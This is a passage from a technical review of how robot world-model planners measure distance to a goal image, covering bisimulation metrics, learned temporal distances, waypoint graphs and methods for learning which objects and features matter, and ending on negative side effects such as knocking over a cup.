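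To prevent collapse, the researchers added two other sources of information. One is an extra reward for reaching states that the model predicts badly, and the other is a loss that trains the latents so that the action between two consecutive states can be predicted from them. They tested these additions on a pole-balancing task that gave reward only when the pole was within 1% of the usual range of angles. DBC struggled, but limiting the size of the latents was enough to match soft actor-critic. On a hill-climbing task with added noise, only the versions that combined the size limit with the extra reward succeeded.

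The training signal used in place of reward affects the goal distance. An arm moves with every command, so a loss that recovers the action will preserve information about the arm, but it will preserve information about the object only during contact. The same concern probably applies to *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024), which builds a bisimulation-like metric from what the agent can control, without using reward.

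*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces the true reward with a noisy prediction. Two random predictions almost never agree exactly, so the difference between them stays above zero even where no reward exists. The paper proves that this prevents collapse. But if the noise has the same standard deviation σ everywhere and the predictions are otherwise zero, the average difference is 1.13σ for every pair of states. With γ = 0.9, every distance is then 11.3σ, whether the states differ in the object's position or only in the background. The noise keeps the latents apart but doesn't indicate which differences matter, so the encoder has to learn that from rewards the agent eventually finds.

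### The 2025 revision

In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) objected to the reward term because it compares average rewards, which can hide differences. In their example, the policy chooses between two actions in each of two states, and in both states one action gives a reward of 0 and the other gives 1. The averages are equal, so the standard distance is 0, even though the policy is choosing between different actions in the two states. The revised metric takes the reward difference for each pair of actions, one from each state, before averaging. The four equally likely pairs differ by 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the reward term becomes 0.5.

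Comparing one of these states with itself, using two independent choices of action, also gives 0.5, so the goal distance could be above zero even when the agent is already at its goal. This problem disappears if the policy always takes the same action in a given state. The cosine distance that the team used in one version of its encoder also avoids it, because that distance is zero for identical latents.

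The revision also adjusts the balance between present rewards and later states during training, instead of using a fixed γ. The team tested the old and new metrics on nine simulated control tasks by adding them to DrQ-v2, a method that learns control from images. Two older metrics, MICo and SimSR, each scored below plain DrQ-v2 on seven tasks. With the revisions, MICo beat plain DrQ-v2 on eight tasks and SimSR did so on all nine. The revised versions also learned faster than the originals on three Meta-World tasks, including hammering. Each of the team's own results averages three runs. All the agents had the task's reward, so these gains again concern the policy's input.

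### Does the metric do the work?

Most bisimulation methods also train the encoder to predict rewards or its own next latent, which makes it hard to tell what the metric contributes. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni et al., 2025) compared five such methods with soft actor-critic and DeepMDP, which use no metric, in 370 combinations of task and distraction. DBC consistently did worst, while soft actor-critic and DeepMDP were strong throughout. On six tasks where the agents received numbers instead of images, normalising DeepMDP's latents made it perform as well as SimSR, the best metric method on those tasks. On one of the six, turning an object with a finger, normalisation raised DeepMDP's score from 168 to 926 out of 1,000.

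The team also measured the encoders directly. For each observation they made a second one with the same underlying state and different noise, and called the average latent distance between the two Pos. The average distance between unrelated observations was Neg. Their score is

(Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos),

which is 1 if the noise never changes the latent and 0 if it changes the latent as much as moving to a random state does.

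To isolate the effect of the metric loss, Luo and colleagues trained separate encoders on that loss alone while a soft actor-critic agent collected the data. These encoders removed some noise, but less than an encoder trained only to predict its own next latent. They conclude that the metric loss adds little by itself. This is also relevant to *JEPA-Bisim*, which trains its encoder on both next-latent prediction and a bisimulation loss.

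One theoretical reason for the weak results is that the on-policy metric is guaranteed to ignore irrelevant noise only if the policy ignores it too. If a policy turns left when the background is red and right when it is blue, the two backgrounds lead to different rewards and futures, so the metric separates them. Luo and colleagues show that even an optimal policy can behave this way, for instance if both turns are equally good. The older metric, which considers every action, ignores irrelevant noise completely but is too hard to compute.

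The standard tests may also have been too easy. Many earlier papers used grey videos as backgrounds, but these made the tasks barely harder for soft actor-critic and DeepMDP than a clean background. Random noise in every background pixel was much harder. All these distractions change independently of the agent's actions and don't affect the reward. A robot's arm differs on both counts, because the agent moves it and needs it to reach the object. A high score on these tests therefore would not show that an encoder gives the object more weight than the arm.

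## Distances learned from time and dynamics

The number of steps between two frames of a robot recording measures progress without needing a reward. A temporal distance is a network trained to estimate that number. If correcting the hand takes 2 steps and delivering the object takes 24, the misplaced object counts twelve times as much as the misplaced hand, and nobody has to mark the object. Whole-image distances give more weight to the hand than to the object. But the network learns step counts from examples, and it can learn to estimate them from the arm alone.

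### Learning to count steps

The simplest method is to train a network by regression to output k when given two frames that are k steps apart in the same recording. These pairs never include two states that lie far apart, so in LEXA, Mendonca and colleagues added some pairs from different trajectories and labelled them with the maximum distance. LEXA takes its pairs from trajectories that its goal-reaching policy generates inside the world model, and the policy's reward is minus the predicted distance. *Temporal-Distance JEPA* trains a planner's cost on the same two kinds of pair, taken from recorded demonstrations. It treats pairs from different recordings as only heuristic negatives, since two recordings can pass through nearly the same state.

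Regression learns how many steps the recorded behaviour took, which may be many more than necessary. If a robot wandered for 25 steps between two states that are 5 steps apart, the label is 25. LEXA reduces this error by retraining the distance on its latest policy, so the estimates should approach the length of the shortest route as the policy improves.

A step count also depends on direction. Knocking a block off a table might take 3 steps and putting it back 40. Step counts should also obey the triangle inequality, which means that going from A to C can't take longer than going from A to B and then from B to C. *Learning Temporal Distances* points out that earlier definitions broke this rule when actions had random outcomes, which makes shortest paths harder to find.

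### When arm errors are cheap

LEXA's argument is that a robot can undo even a large change in its own pose within a few steps, so a step count mostly reflects the objects. Suppose the hand moves 2.5 cm per step:

| Invented state | Steps left |
|---|---|
| Block in place, hand 5 cm from its goal pose | 2 |
| Hand in its goal pose, block out of place (8 steps to reach it, 8 to push it, 8 to return) | 24 |
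| Button not pressed, hand 40 cm away (16 steps to reach it, 1 to press) | 17 |
| Button not pressed, hand touching it | 1 |

The argument holds for the block. The exchange rate is 2/24, or about 0.08, whereas whole-image distances usually gave values well above 1. The count also falls from 24 to 16 as the hand approaches the block, so even a planner with a short horizon can lower it by starting the approach.

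Of the 17 steps needed to press the button, 16 are spent moving the arm to it. With an exact step count, the planner would still press the button, because the remaining distance is 1 when the hand is only touching it and 0 once it is pressed. But a learned estimate that is off by 2 steps can't distinguish these two states.

The argument can also fail for the block. If every recording shows a successful push, the block is always in place when the hand reaches its final pose, so the network can predict the remaining steps from the hand alone. If a planner then moves the hand through empty air to that pose, the network may estimate 0 remaining steps when the true number is 24. Training never corrects this error, because no recording shows the hand in its final pose with the block untouched.

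LEXA's results support the argument. Its temporal reward did better than cosine similarity in the kitchen and in the scene with two bins, where most of the gap came from tasks that involved both blocks. On an older benchmark, it left a pushed puck 2.3 cm from its goal, compared with 4.9 cm for Skew-Fit. But a learned temporal distance is not enough by itself. Dynamical distance learning, an earlier method that Mendonca and colleagues reimplemented, reached none of the kitchen goals and 35% of those with the bins. They attribute this to poor exploration.

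Drawing LEXA's training pairs from imagined trajectories may also have helped. If the policy starts matching only the arm to the goal, these trajectories will include states where the hand is in the right place but the object is not, and the distance can learn from them.

### Shortest paths from random movement

Tian and colleagues expected the opposite problem, that learned distances would depend too much on the arm because its position predicts so well how far apart two states are. Their system, MBOLD, learned from 10,000 episodes of random movement in each simulated environment, with 30 steps per episode and no rewards.

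Random movement rarely follows the shortest path, so they replaced regression with Q-learning. The reward is 1 if the next image is the goal and 0 otherwise, and an episode ends at the goal. The best achievable Q-value is then

Q(s, a, g) = γ^d, so d = log Q / log γ,

where d is the number of steps still needed after action a. With γ = 0.8, a Q-value of 0.33 means about 5 more steps. Because each update assumes the best next action, Q-learning can join pieces of different recordings into a route shorter than any single recording shows. The researchers call the result a functional distance.

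The network also needs examples of goals that the robot did not reach. Two frames chosen at random usually differ in the arm as well as the objects, so the network could distinguish them from the arm alone. The team instead searched other recordings for frames with nearly the same joint angles, where the arm matches but the objects are probably somewhere else. Half of the training examples used such goals. The search requires joint readings but no object positions.

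MBOLD plans by predicting 13 steps of video and scoring the last frame. It pushed an object to within 5 cm of its goal in 55% of trials when the object was alone on the table, and in 45% when there were two other objects. When the goal image showed the arm withdrawn from a single object, it succeeded in 40% of trials. With the same video model, the functional distance beat both the latent distance of a variational autoencoder and ordinary step-count regression on every pushing task. The goals with matching arms helped most when the arm had to withdraw. On a real robot, MBOLD opened a drawer in 8 of 10 trials and closed it in 7 of 10, while a planner that used pixel error opened it in 5 and closed it in none.

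Training with the matched-arm goals made the arm less accurate in return. In tasks where an object had to move, the hand ended within 5 cm of its goal in 64% of trials, compared with 83% for a distance trained without those goals. When only the arm had to move, the rates were close, at 89% and 92%. The real robot, however, finished reaching tasks an average of 14 cm from the goal with MBOLD and 6.6 cm with pixel error. Hara and Suzuki found a similar trade-off when they made the cube's position easier to read from a latent.

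### Predicting only what has to change

A world model can also be trained to concentrate on the task. Nair, Savarese and Finn (2020), in *Goal-Aware Prediction*, gave the encoder both the current image s and the goal image g, and trained a decoder to reconstruct only the difference between them:

z = f(s, g), and the decoder outputs g − s.

Anything that looks the same in both images subtracts to zero, so the latent doesn't have to store it. The world model predicts how z changes with each action, and the planner compares the predicted latents with f(g, g), the latent of a finished task. During training, the goal is the last frame of a 30-step clip.

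This is because a planner needs accurate predictions for good plans much more than for bad ones. Suppose the best plan has a true cost of 2, another plan costs 10, and any plan within 1 of the best is acceptable. The planner will avoid the bad plan if its cost estimate is off by less than 1 for the best plan and by less than (10 − 2) − 1 = 7 for the bad one. The worse a plan is, the larger the error can be without the planner choosing it.

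Of the models compared, the trained model had the highest average prediction error over 1,000 random action sequences but by far the lowest error on the ten best sequences. In simulation, it improved success by 10 to 20 percentage points on three of the four block and door tasks. The gain was especially clear when the robot had to push two blocks.

This removes motionless clutter from the latent but not the arm, which appears in the difference image whenever it is out of its goal pose and is still much larger than the block. The model also left out what happened when a bad plan struck blocks that should have stayed still, so its planner may not predict that damage. Nair, Savarese and Finn also expect trouble with moving distractors and changing light, because those show up in the difference too.

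### Six object tasks with exact dynamics

In November 2026, Sakib and colleagues compared several planning costs on the six Meta-World object tasks where the released whole-image cost had solved 0 of 72 episodes. They again used the simulator to supply the outcome of every plan. One of the costs was TEMPO, a temporal distance that Moukheiber, Xue and Chen had proposed the month before.

*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026), which reimplements TEMPO, sets out how it works. A small network F maps each latent into a space where straight-line distance should represent time:

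‖F(z_t) − F(z_{t+k})‖ ≈ k/κ, for k up to 75 steps,

where κ converts steps into distance. Frames between 75 and 200 steps apart must be at least 3 units apart. The planner then blends this distance with the ordinary one:

C = (1 − w) · ‖ẑ − z_g‖² + w · d̄² · ‖F(ẑ) − F(z_g)‖².

The constant d̄ puts the two parts on the same scale. Unless w is 1, some of the whole-image cost remains, along with its bias towards the arm. The distance is also the same in both directions, although the true number of steps may differ. Each training pair comes from a single recording, so TEMPO lacks MBOLD's deliberate examples in which the arm is in place but the object is not.

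These were the success rates, with 12 episodes per task:

| Planning cost | Six object tasks | Closing a drawer | Arm-only task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released whole-image cost | 0% | 100% | 96% |
| TEMPO | 0% | 100% | 42% |
| Cost trained with the simulator's state labels | 11% | 100% | 58% |
| Two-stage cost, one round of training on planner states | 56% | 100% | 92% |
| Two-stage cost, two rounds | 68% | 100% | 83% |

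Sakib and colleagues attribute TEMPO's 0% to arm travel time, which still dominates the learned distance. That fits the button example, where reaching takes nearly all the steps. But it can't be the full explanation, because a distance that measured arm travel well should have done well on the arm-only task, where TEMPO fell to 42%.

The two-stage cost estimates the distance from the hand to the object before contact, and from the object to its goal afterwards. It was trained on states the planner had visited, which probably included many of the near misses that successful demonstrations lack. After the second round of training, success at pressing a button rose from 25% to 83%, but success at opening a drawer fell from 83% to 25%.

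Even with this cost, success fell back to nearly zero when the team replaced the simulator with the learned predictor, because the predicted latents did not capture the fine details of contact.

*Time-to-Goal* (2026) uses a cost of the same kind as TEMPO. It keeps LeWorldModel's encoder and predictor frozen and replaces only the planning cost with a learned temporal distance, averaged over the last few predicted states.

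In mazes, the order of frames can be enough to learn a useful goal distance. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) trains a small adapter on a frozen image encoder so that later frames of a successful run score closer to the goal than earlier ones. Training begins with starting points near the goal and gradually moves them farther away. Success rose from 54% to 98% in a two-room scene and from 82% to 96% in a simple maze. The ball in these scenes is the agent itself, so there is no separate arm to distort the goal distance.

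### Encoders that learn from actions

Some encoders learn by predicting the robot's action from two consecutive latents. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong added this kind of loss to a bisimulation encoder. The loss forces the latent to encode the arm, but a latent that encoded only the arm could predict the action perfectly. An encoder trained to keep whatever the robot can control over many steps is more likely to include the block, since the robot can eventually move it. Nothing in its training would remove the arm, though, because the arm responds at every step.

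An encoder trained to predict actions can still work well for planning. *Goal-Aware Prediction* beat a model trained this way on all four of its tasks. But in tests by Zeng and colleagues, Sensorimotor World Models, which adds an action-prediction loss to its training, solved 84% of cube trials, compared with 70% for LeWorldModel. Losses other than action prediction can preserve information about the cube. On Reacher, where the arm is the entire task, Sensorimotor World Models scored 73%, compared with 82% for LeWorldModel. Even when an encoder retains information about the arm, a planner may not be able to use it accurately.

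### PhyLatent

Zeng and colleagues designed PhyLatent to fix the mistakes they had found in LeWorldModel's cube runs. They kept the encoder, the predictor and the planner, and added five training losses:

- One penalises any change in the latent when only the brightness or colour of the image changes.
- Another trains a small network to read physical quantities, such as positions and angles, from both real and predicted latents.
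- A third aligns each predicted future with the latent of what really happened.
- A fourth pushes predicted futures apart when the actions differ.
- The last adds noise to a future latent and trains a network to identify the noise.

The extra networks are dropped before planning, but training requires the true physical quantities from a simulator. Of the 28 quantities for the cube task, nine describe the cube and 19 describe the arm and gripper. The loss that separates futures also favors the arm. It uses the difference between two actions to approximate the difference between their outcomes, so it separates the futures of two different arm movements even if neither touches the cube.

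With goals 25 steps away, the planner had these success rates:

| Training | Cube | TwoRoom | Reacher | Push-T | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 69.7% | 83.2% | 82.3% | 84.5% | 79.9% |
| LeWorldModel with the physical quantities only | 80.7% | 96.3% | 67.2% | 82.8% | 81.8% |
| PhyLatent | 81.7% | 96.8% | 82.2% | 85.5% | 86.5% |

Learning the physical quantities accounts for 11 of the 12 points gained on the cube task, so most of that improvement depends on having true positions supplied. The other losses seem to matter mainly because they prevent the drop on Reacher. The gain was largest in the quarter of trials where the cube had to move farthest, with success rising from 27% to 60%. Each model had one training run per task, so the figures don't show how much the results would vary between runs.

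PhyLatent also made fewer errors than LeWorldModel when ranking near and far images (32.8% versus 45.5%). But better ranking did not always mean better planning. Removing the loss that aligns predicted and real futures lowered PhyLatent's error rate further, to 28.9%, but also lowered its success on the cube task from 81.7% to 79.3%.

### Moving the target closer

Another remedy keeps the encoder and the distance but changes the planner's goal. Sakib and colleagues used the released cost with a demonstration frame 20 steps ahead as the goal. This solved 65 of the 72 object episodes, better than every cost in the table above. The arm still dominated the distance, but that no longer mattered much, because following the arm's recorded poses also moved the object as in the recording. Pushing was the exception, with a 50% success rate. The frames came from the test episode's own demonstration,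 which a robot facing a new task would not have, so the result is an upper bound.

Graph Anchors, the planner the team built on this idea, takes its nearby targets from the world model's training data. It stores every fifth frame as a node and links consecutive nodes in the order the robot visited them. It also links nodes from different episodes if their latents are about as close as those of two consecutive nodes. Latent distance is reliable over such short ranges. To reach a goal image, the system finds the shortest path through the graph, aims at a node a few moves ahead and replans as the agent advances. It scores each plan by how close the plan ever comes to that node, so the agent can pass through without stopping.

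This is enough in a medium-sized PointMaze, where success on goals 200 steps away rose from 13% to 85%. On Push-T, the same settings raised success on goals 150 steps away only from 5% to 30%. The shortest paths there kept jumping between episodes, and a typical jump moved the block 22 pixels without any recorded push.

The planner therefore gives each jump a weight of 3 and each recorded move a weight of 1. With equal weights of 1, a route with two recorded moves and two jumps would total 4 and a route with six recorded moves would total 6, so the planner would take the jumps. With the new weights, the totals are 8 and 6, so it follows the recorded push. With this weighting and a closer target, success on Push-T reached 71%.

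A distance that ranks the block's progress more accurately may still lead to worse plans. In the same study, the team reimplemented You and colleagues' method, which measures distance along paths between stored latents without using the order of the recorded frames. It ranked the block's progress correctly 72% of the time, compared with 65% for Graph Anchors, but it solved only 11% of the distant Push-T goals. About two-thirds of the hops on its routes moved the block more than 15 pixels, farther than a single push could move it.

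*Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* also found that waypoints helped more than a better latent cost. On difficult TwoRoom goals, the best single latent cost reached 26.5%, while a system that used waypoints reached 78.8% to 92.7%.

Graph Anchors can follow only routes that its recordings cover, and following one does not enable the robot to grasp. On the cube task with goals 150 steps away, success rose from 19% to only 39%. In 15 of 40 sampled failures with the maze settings, the arm never touched the cube. A person also has to specify whether a task involves contact, and a wrong choice can greatly reduce success. In a large maze, the same model reached 76% of distant goals with the settings for navigation and 13% with those for pushing.

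## Who decides which objects and features count

All of the remedies, including Graph Anchors, require a person to decide something about what the task depends on. A better encoder cannot make that decision from a goal image alone, because the same image can represent different tasks.

### One goal image, two tasks

Suppose a table holds two objects, A and B, and each can be at position 0 or 1. The state (1, 0) means A is at 1 and B is at 0. The objects start at (0, 0), and the goal image shows (1, 1). Two people give the robot this image, but one cares only about moving A and the other only about moving B.

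If the robot has time to move just one object, the first person prefers (1, 0) to (0, 1) and the second prefers the reverse. A distance computed from the images gives each outcome the same number whoever set the goal. If it gives one outcome a lower number than the other, it is wrong for one of the two people, and if the outcomes tie, it gives the robot no reason to choose correctly for either.

This holds for any encoder, however it was trained. Adding the starting image doesn't help, because it is also the same in both tasks. But the argument depends on the robot having to choose between partial outcomes, since a plan that moves both objects satisfies both people.

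A distance can also suit most people but not everyone. If hardly anyone who sets such goals cares where the arm ends up, leaving the arm out of the distance is a good default.

More goal images can supply the missing information. Suppose the first person shows both (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the robot measures its distance to the nearer one. The outcome (1, 0) is then at distance 0 and (0, 1) is at distance 1, which is the order that person wants. The two images show that B's position doesn't matter, but the person had to think to include both.

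The same argument applies to two features of one object, such as a mug's position and the direction of its handle. Haramati and colleagues give the example of colour, which matters only if the goal depends on it. Someone still has to decide how much colour counts, and giving it too little weight can make two swapped blocks of different colours look almost in place.

### Finding the factors and choosing among them

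A disentangled encoder gives each underlying factor of a scene, such as an object's position or colour, its own part of the latent, so changing one factor changes only that part. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee this from unlabelled images without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data.

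The idea is easiest to see with two independent factors, a and b, each drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. Define

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2.

Like a and b, u and v are independent standard Gaussians, and a world built from u and v could produce the same images as one built from a and b. But changing a alone changes both u and v. An encoder that separates a from b therefore mixes u with v, and no one can tell from the images which pair is the real one. The theorem shows how to construct infinitely many such alternatives for any set of independent factors with a probability density.

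Both arguments describe two situations that look identical in the data but need different answers. However, the theorem concerns whether an encoder can find the factors, while the two-task example assumes that it already has. In that example, even if a perfectly disentangled encoder gives the exact positions of A and B, the distance cannot show which one counts.

Mixing the factors doesn't necessarily distort the distance either. Going from (a, b) to (u, v) is a rotation combined with a reflection, which leaves every straight-line distance unchanged. Mixing matters when a designer wants to count only A, because the designer can no longer just drop b and has to find the combination of u and v that equals a, which is (u + v)/√2.

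Built-in assumptions can help an encoder find the factors. Locatello and colleagues note that real scenes may have structure that a suitable encoder can exploit. Slot attention, for example, assumes that a scene consists of a few separate objects. But no assumption about scenes can distinguish the two tasks, because their scenes are the same. Distinguishing them requires information, or a guess, about what the person wants.

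The team also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without access to the true factors. A designer who lets the encoder determine the factors may therefore still need labels to choose among trained encoders. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) recommends that researchers state more explicitly which assumptions and supervision they rely on.

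### What the designer supplies

The table does this for one system or test from each family of remedies.

| Family and example | What selects the objects or features | Training data | Success threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks: Shahriar and colleagues | A text prompt and a detector | Simulated reaching for 15 objects | Hand within 15 cm of the target (real robot) |
| Keypoints: SimToolReal | Four corners of a long box, and the maximum of their errors | Simulated tool-like shapes | Every point within 2 cm |
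| Slots: ECRL with the Chamfer reward | 24 particles per image, matching by appearance, and 20 labelled images to pick out the cubes | Images from random actions, then practice in simulation | Every cube within slightly less than its own radius |
| Bisimulation: the pole-balancing test by Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong | A reward based on the pole's angle | The agent's own experience | Angle within 1% of the usual range |
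| Temporal distance: MBOLD | Training goals in which the arm matches but the objects probably don't | 10,000 episodes of random movement per environment | Object within 5 cm |

MBOLD comes closest to letting the data determine which objects and features count, since nobody marks an object. But its designers still picked training goals to counteract the arm's influence. The success threshold also affects which features count, since a threshold on position alone leaves orientation out of the reported result.

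### Points that predict an expert's actions

Demonstrations contain information that a goal image lacks. If an expert reaches for A in every recording, A is probably what matters. Zhang, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *ATK*, used this to choose keypoints automatically. Their system scatters candidate points over one image of the scene and tracks them through all the demonstrations. It then trains two networks together, one that decides which points to keep and a policy that predicts the expert's actions from the points that remain. Training minimises

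−log π(a | kept points) + α · (number of kept points).

The left-hand term falls as the predictions improve, and α is a fixed penalty for each point kept. With the default α of 0.002, a point is worth keeping if it improves the average log-probability of the expert's action by more than 0.002. Points that the tracker often loses tend to drop out too, because their coordinates predict the action poorly. The researchers recommend a lower α for precise tasks, so a designer still influences how much detail is kept.

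They compared this with three other ways to choose points. GPT-4 and a random selection each picked the same number of points as ATK, and a further version kept every candidate. A real robot learned each task from 30 to 80 demonstrations, and the team ran 20 trials with varied object positions:

| Task | ATK | GPT-4's choice | All points | Random points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging a cloth | 85% | 60% | 10% | 0% |
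| Folding a towel | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Putting a toy grape in an oven | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Filling a pan | 60% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

When the backgrounds, nearby objects and lighting also changed, ATK's success rate fell to between 25% and 70%. Under the same changes, the points GPT-4 chose gave success rates of 25% and 35% on the two cloth tasks.

A test with a simulated clock closely matched the two-task example. One task was to press the button on top, and the other was to turn a hand on the face. ATK kept different points for each task from the same scene and succeeded in 97% of trials for the button and 90% for the hand. With GPT-4's points, the success rate was 91% for the button but only 7% for the hand.

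These points served as input to a policy, and points that work well as input don't always work well for defining a goal. If the robot has to steer round a vase, points on the vase help predict the robot's actions, even if the person doesn't care exactly where the vase ends up. Demonstrations can also fail to show which object matters. If A and B always stand side by side, points on either one predict the expert's movements equally well. The study doesn't compare ATK's points with points chosen by a person, so it doesn't show whether ATK matches human judgement.

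### Points chosen by what the robot will do

*AFFORD2ACT* (Singh, Torshizi and colleagues, 2025) does make that comparison. A person gives the system a short prompt such as "pour" or "cut_with". An affordance model, which predicts where on an object an action would take place, marks the relevant region. The system groups the image features inside that region to choose up to 15 points, finds the same parts on other objects, and adds 4 points on the robot's gripper. The policy receives only these points, at most 19 in total.

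The robot learned six tasks from 40 demonstrations each. It succeeded in 92% of trials with familiar objects and 82% in unfamiliar settings, about as well as with points that experts picked by hand. It did worse with points spread over the whole object. According to the researchers, this is because a policy needs the handle, rim or edge involved in the action, and a mask of the whole mug covers much more.

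The useful points also change during a task. The policy learns a weight for each point at every step, and when the robot cuts something, the largest weights move from the tip of the blade to the handle. Replacing the learned weights with equal ones reduced success from 92% to 52%. A goal distance with fixed weights cannot adjust this way, although it may not need to if it scores only the final outcome.

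The most common failure was a wrong or incomplete region from the affordance model. In one stirring trial, badly placed points made the gripper collide with the spatula. An error in selecting the object or part carries through to later steps, as false detections in a mask do.

### Rewards written by a vision-language model

IKER, a system from Patel and colleagues, uses a model to specify more of the goal. It places numbered keypoints on an image of the scene and gives the image to GPT-4o with a written instruction. The model writes a short program that chooses which object to move and calculates where its keypoints should go. A policy then learns in simulation to move the keypoints there.

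People still designed the form of the reward. It combines terms for approaching the object, moving its points in the right direction and bringing them close to their targets, with a bonus for success and penalties for excessive movement, excessive force and dropping the object. Each term has a fixed weight.

The researchers compared the model's targets with targets labelled by people:

| Task | People, simulation | Model, simulation | People, real robot | Model, real robot |
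|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a shoe on a rack | 94.5% | 77.8% | 80% | 70% |
| Pushing a shoe next to its pair | 87.1% | 71.6% | 70% | 60% |
| Pushing a book | 90.1% | 67.9% | 80% | 60% |
| Turning a book on a shelf | 84.8% | 85.8% | 80% | 70% |

People's targets did better than the model's in every task except simulated book-turning, where the model's did better by one point. On the real robot, with 10 trials per task, people's targets succeeded in 31 of 40 trials and the model's in 26. Some of the failures occurred because GPT-4o chose the wrong keypoints or used only one of an object's four keypoints. Newer models may choose keypoints better.

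When GPT-4o had to specify the goal as an object's position and rotation instead of as keypoints, success in simulation fell sharply, to between 27% and 37%. Targets specified by people worked about equally well in both forms. GPT-4o apparently had trouble calculating rotations, which it didn't need to do with keypoints.

The model could also identify an object as relevant when it wasn't part of the desired result. When the task was to put a pair of shoes on a rack blocked by a shoe box, the model first had the robot push the box aside. In 10 trials, the robot moved the box in 8, placed the first shoe in 5 and placed both shoes in 4. A distance based only on the shoes would not have decreased when the robot moved the box.

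### Learning what matters from people

A person can also correct the choice after seeing what the robot does. Much of this work writes the reward as a weighted sum of features,

R = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …,

where each φ measures something about the scene, such as the distance from the hand to a laptop, and each θ sets how much it counts. If a feature is missing, no choice of weights can make up for it.

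In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a robot carries a cup over a laptop and a person pushes its arm away. The robot first checks whether its existing features can explain the push. If they can't, it asks for "feature traces". The person places the hand above the laptop, where the missing feature is strongest, and moves it away until the distance seems safe. A network then learns a feature φ that falls along each trace, using

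P(s ranks above s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′)).

Every pair of states in a trace gives one comparison, so a 39-state trace, the average length in these experiments, gives 741 comparisons. A trace is much more informative than a demonstration, which shows the combined effect of all the features. When the number of traces equaled the number of demonstrations, the learned reward was closer to the true reward than the one a standard method learned from demonstrations alone.

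Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught features in a simulator. Their features were far better than untrained ones and not significantly different from those taught by experts. But Bobu and colleagues told the participants which features to teach, so the study doesn't show whether people can recognise a missing feature themselves. The network also received positions of joints and objects rather than images. Training on positions and orientations together worked poorly, so the researchers chose one or the other for each feature. A longer version, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), also covers robots that learn the combined reward from recorded demonstrations after a person has taught each feature.

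In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) used feedback to retrain the image encoder itself. Their method, RAPL, uses rankings of three videos at a time and trains the encoder to give similarly ranked videos similar latents. The robot's reward then depends on how closely the latents of its video match those of a preferred one. The encoder responded mainly to the gripper at the start of training, and mainly to the objects and the goal region by the end.

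In simulation, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. RAPL's reward led to about 70% success, similar to the rate with the true reward. None of the other encoders got much above 10%, even with the same method of comparing videos. All the policies received the true positions as input, so the difference came from the reward. RAPL used 150 rankings, and 25 were enough for about 45% success. A program that knew the true reward supplied the rankings, and real people would probably be less consistent.

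In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) then used 20 rankings from real people to adjust policies on a real robot, a fifth of the human feedback otherwise needed. One task was to pick up a bag of chips by its edges without crushing the chips. A goal image of the lifted bag might not show whether they were intact. Rankings are still slow to collect, and 200 for a single task took about a day.

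People can specify what matters more quickly in words. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to mark which of 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant to an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". During training, the method adds noise to each number marked irrelevant and penalises any resulting change in the reward. It doesn't set these numbers to zero, because that would lose useful information whenever the language model made a mistake. If the instruction is only "Stay away", the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path to infer what the person was avoiding. The method performed up to 15% better than earlier ones that learn rewards from language, and needed up to 4.7 times less data.

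The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) estimates which features its demonstrations leave unclear and asks for more demonstrations of those features. In one test with distractors such as a fork and a marker, GPT-5.2 first removed features that it judged irrelevant to carrying coffee.

FLEX, from *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), edits the list of features after each spoken or written correction. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", for example, it adds a feature for the laptop, widens it to cover all electronics and removes one for a bowl that no longer seems relevant. Demonstrations then set the weight of each feature. In a navigation test that needed all three kinds of edit, FLEX scored 0.99 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible behaviour) to 1 (the best), compared with 0.69 for a method that could only add features and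 0.83 for one that could only remove them.

Twelve study participants rated FLEX above the add-only method for task performance, understanding their intent, and avoiding unintended consequences. The preferences, which the researchers had chosen in advance, were widely shared ones, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. FLEX relies on a language model's common sense, which is less reliable for unusual preferences. FLEX also cannot use a correction like "even further away" to change a weight.

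### Damage to the rest of the scene

A distance that covers only the named object does not increase when anything else is damaged. Suppose a robot has to push a block past a cup, and a knocked-over cup adds 4 to the whole-image distance, the same as a misplaced block in the earlier patch counts. With a mask on the block, a plan that knocks over the cup and one that goes round it both score 0. If the safe route is too long for the planning horizon, the planner will choose the route that hits the cup.

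AI safety researchers call this a negative side effect. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave the example of a robot that knocks over a vase because doing so lets it move a box faster. They pointed out that an objective covering one part of the environment implicitly treats the rest as unimportant.

A whole-image distance does penalize knocking over the cup, because the goal image shows it upright. But this protection is weak, since the penalty depends on how much of the image changes. If the cup is small and knocking it over adds only 1 to the distance, the robot ends at a distance of 1 by delivering the block and knocking over the cup, and at 4 by doing nothing, so it still gains by hitting the cup.

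A goal image also leaves out what happens along the way. In one of RAPL's tests, a robot had to push an object to a goal while keeping it out of a forbidden zone. A reward based on distance to the goal image kept rising as the object neared the goal, even when its path crossed the zone. The true reward subtracted 2 for every step the object was too close to the zone.

The natural reply is to add the missing cost back:

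C = block error + λ · (change in everything else except the robot).

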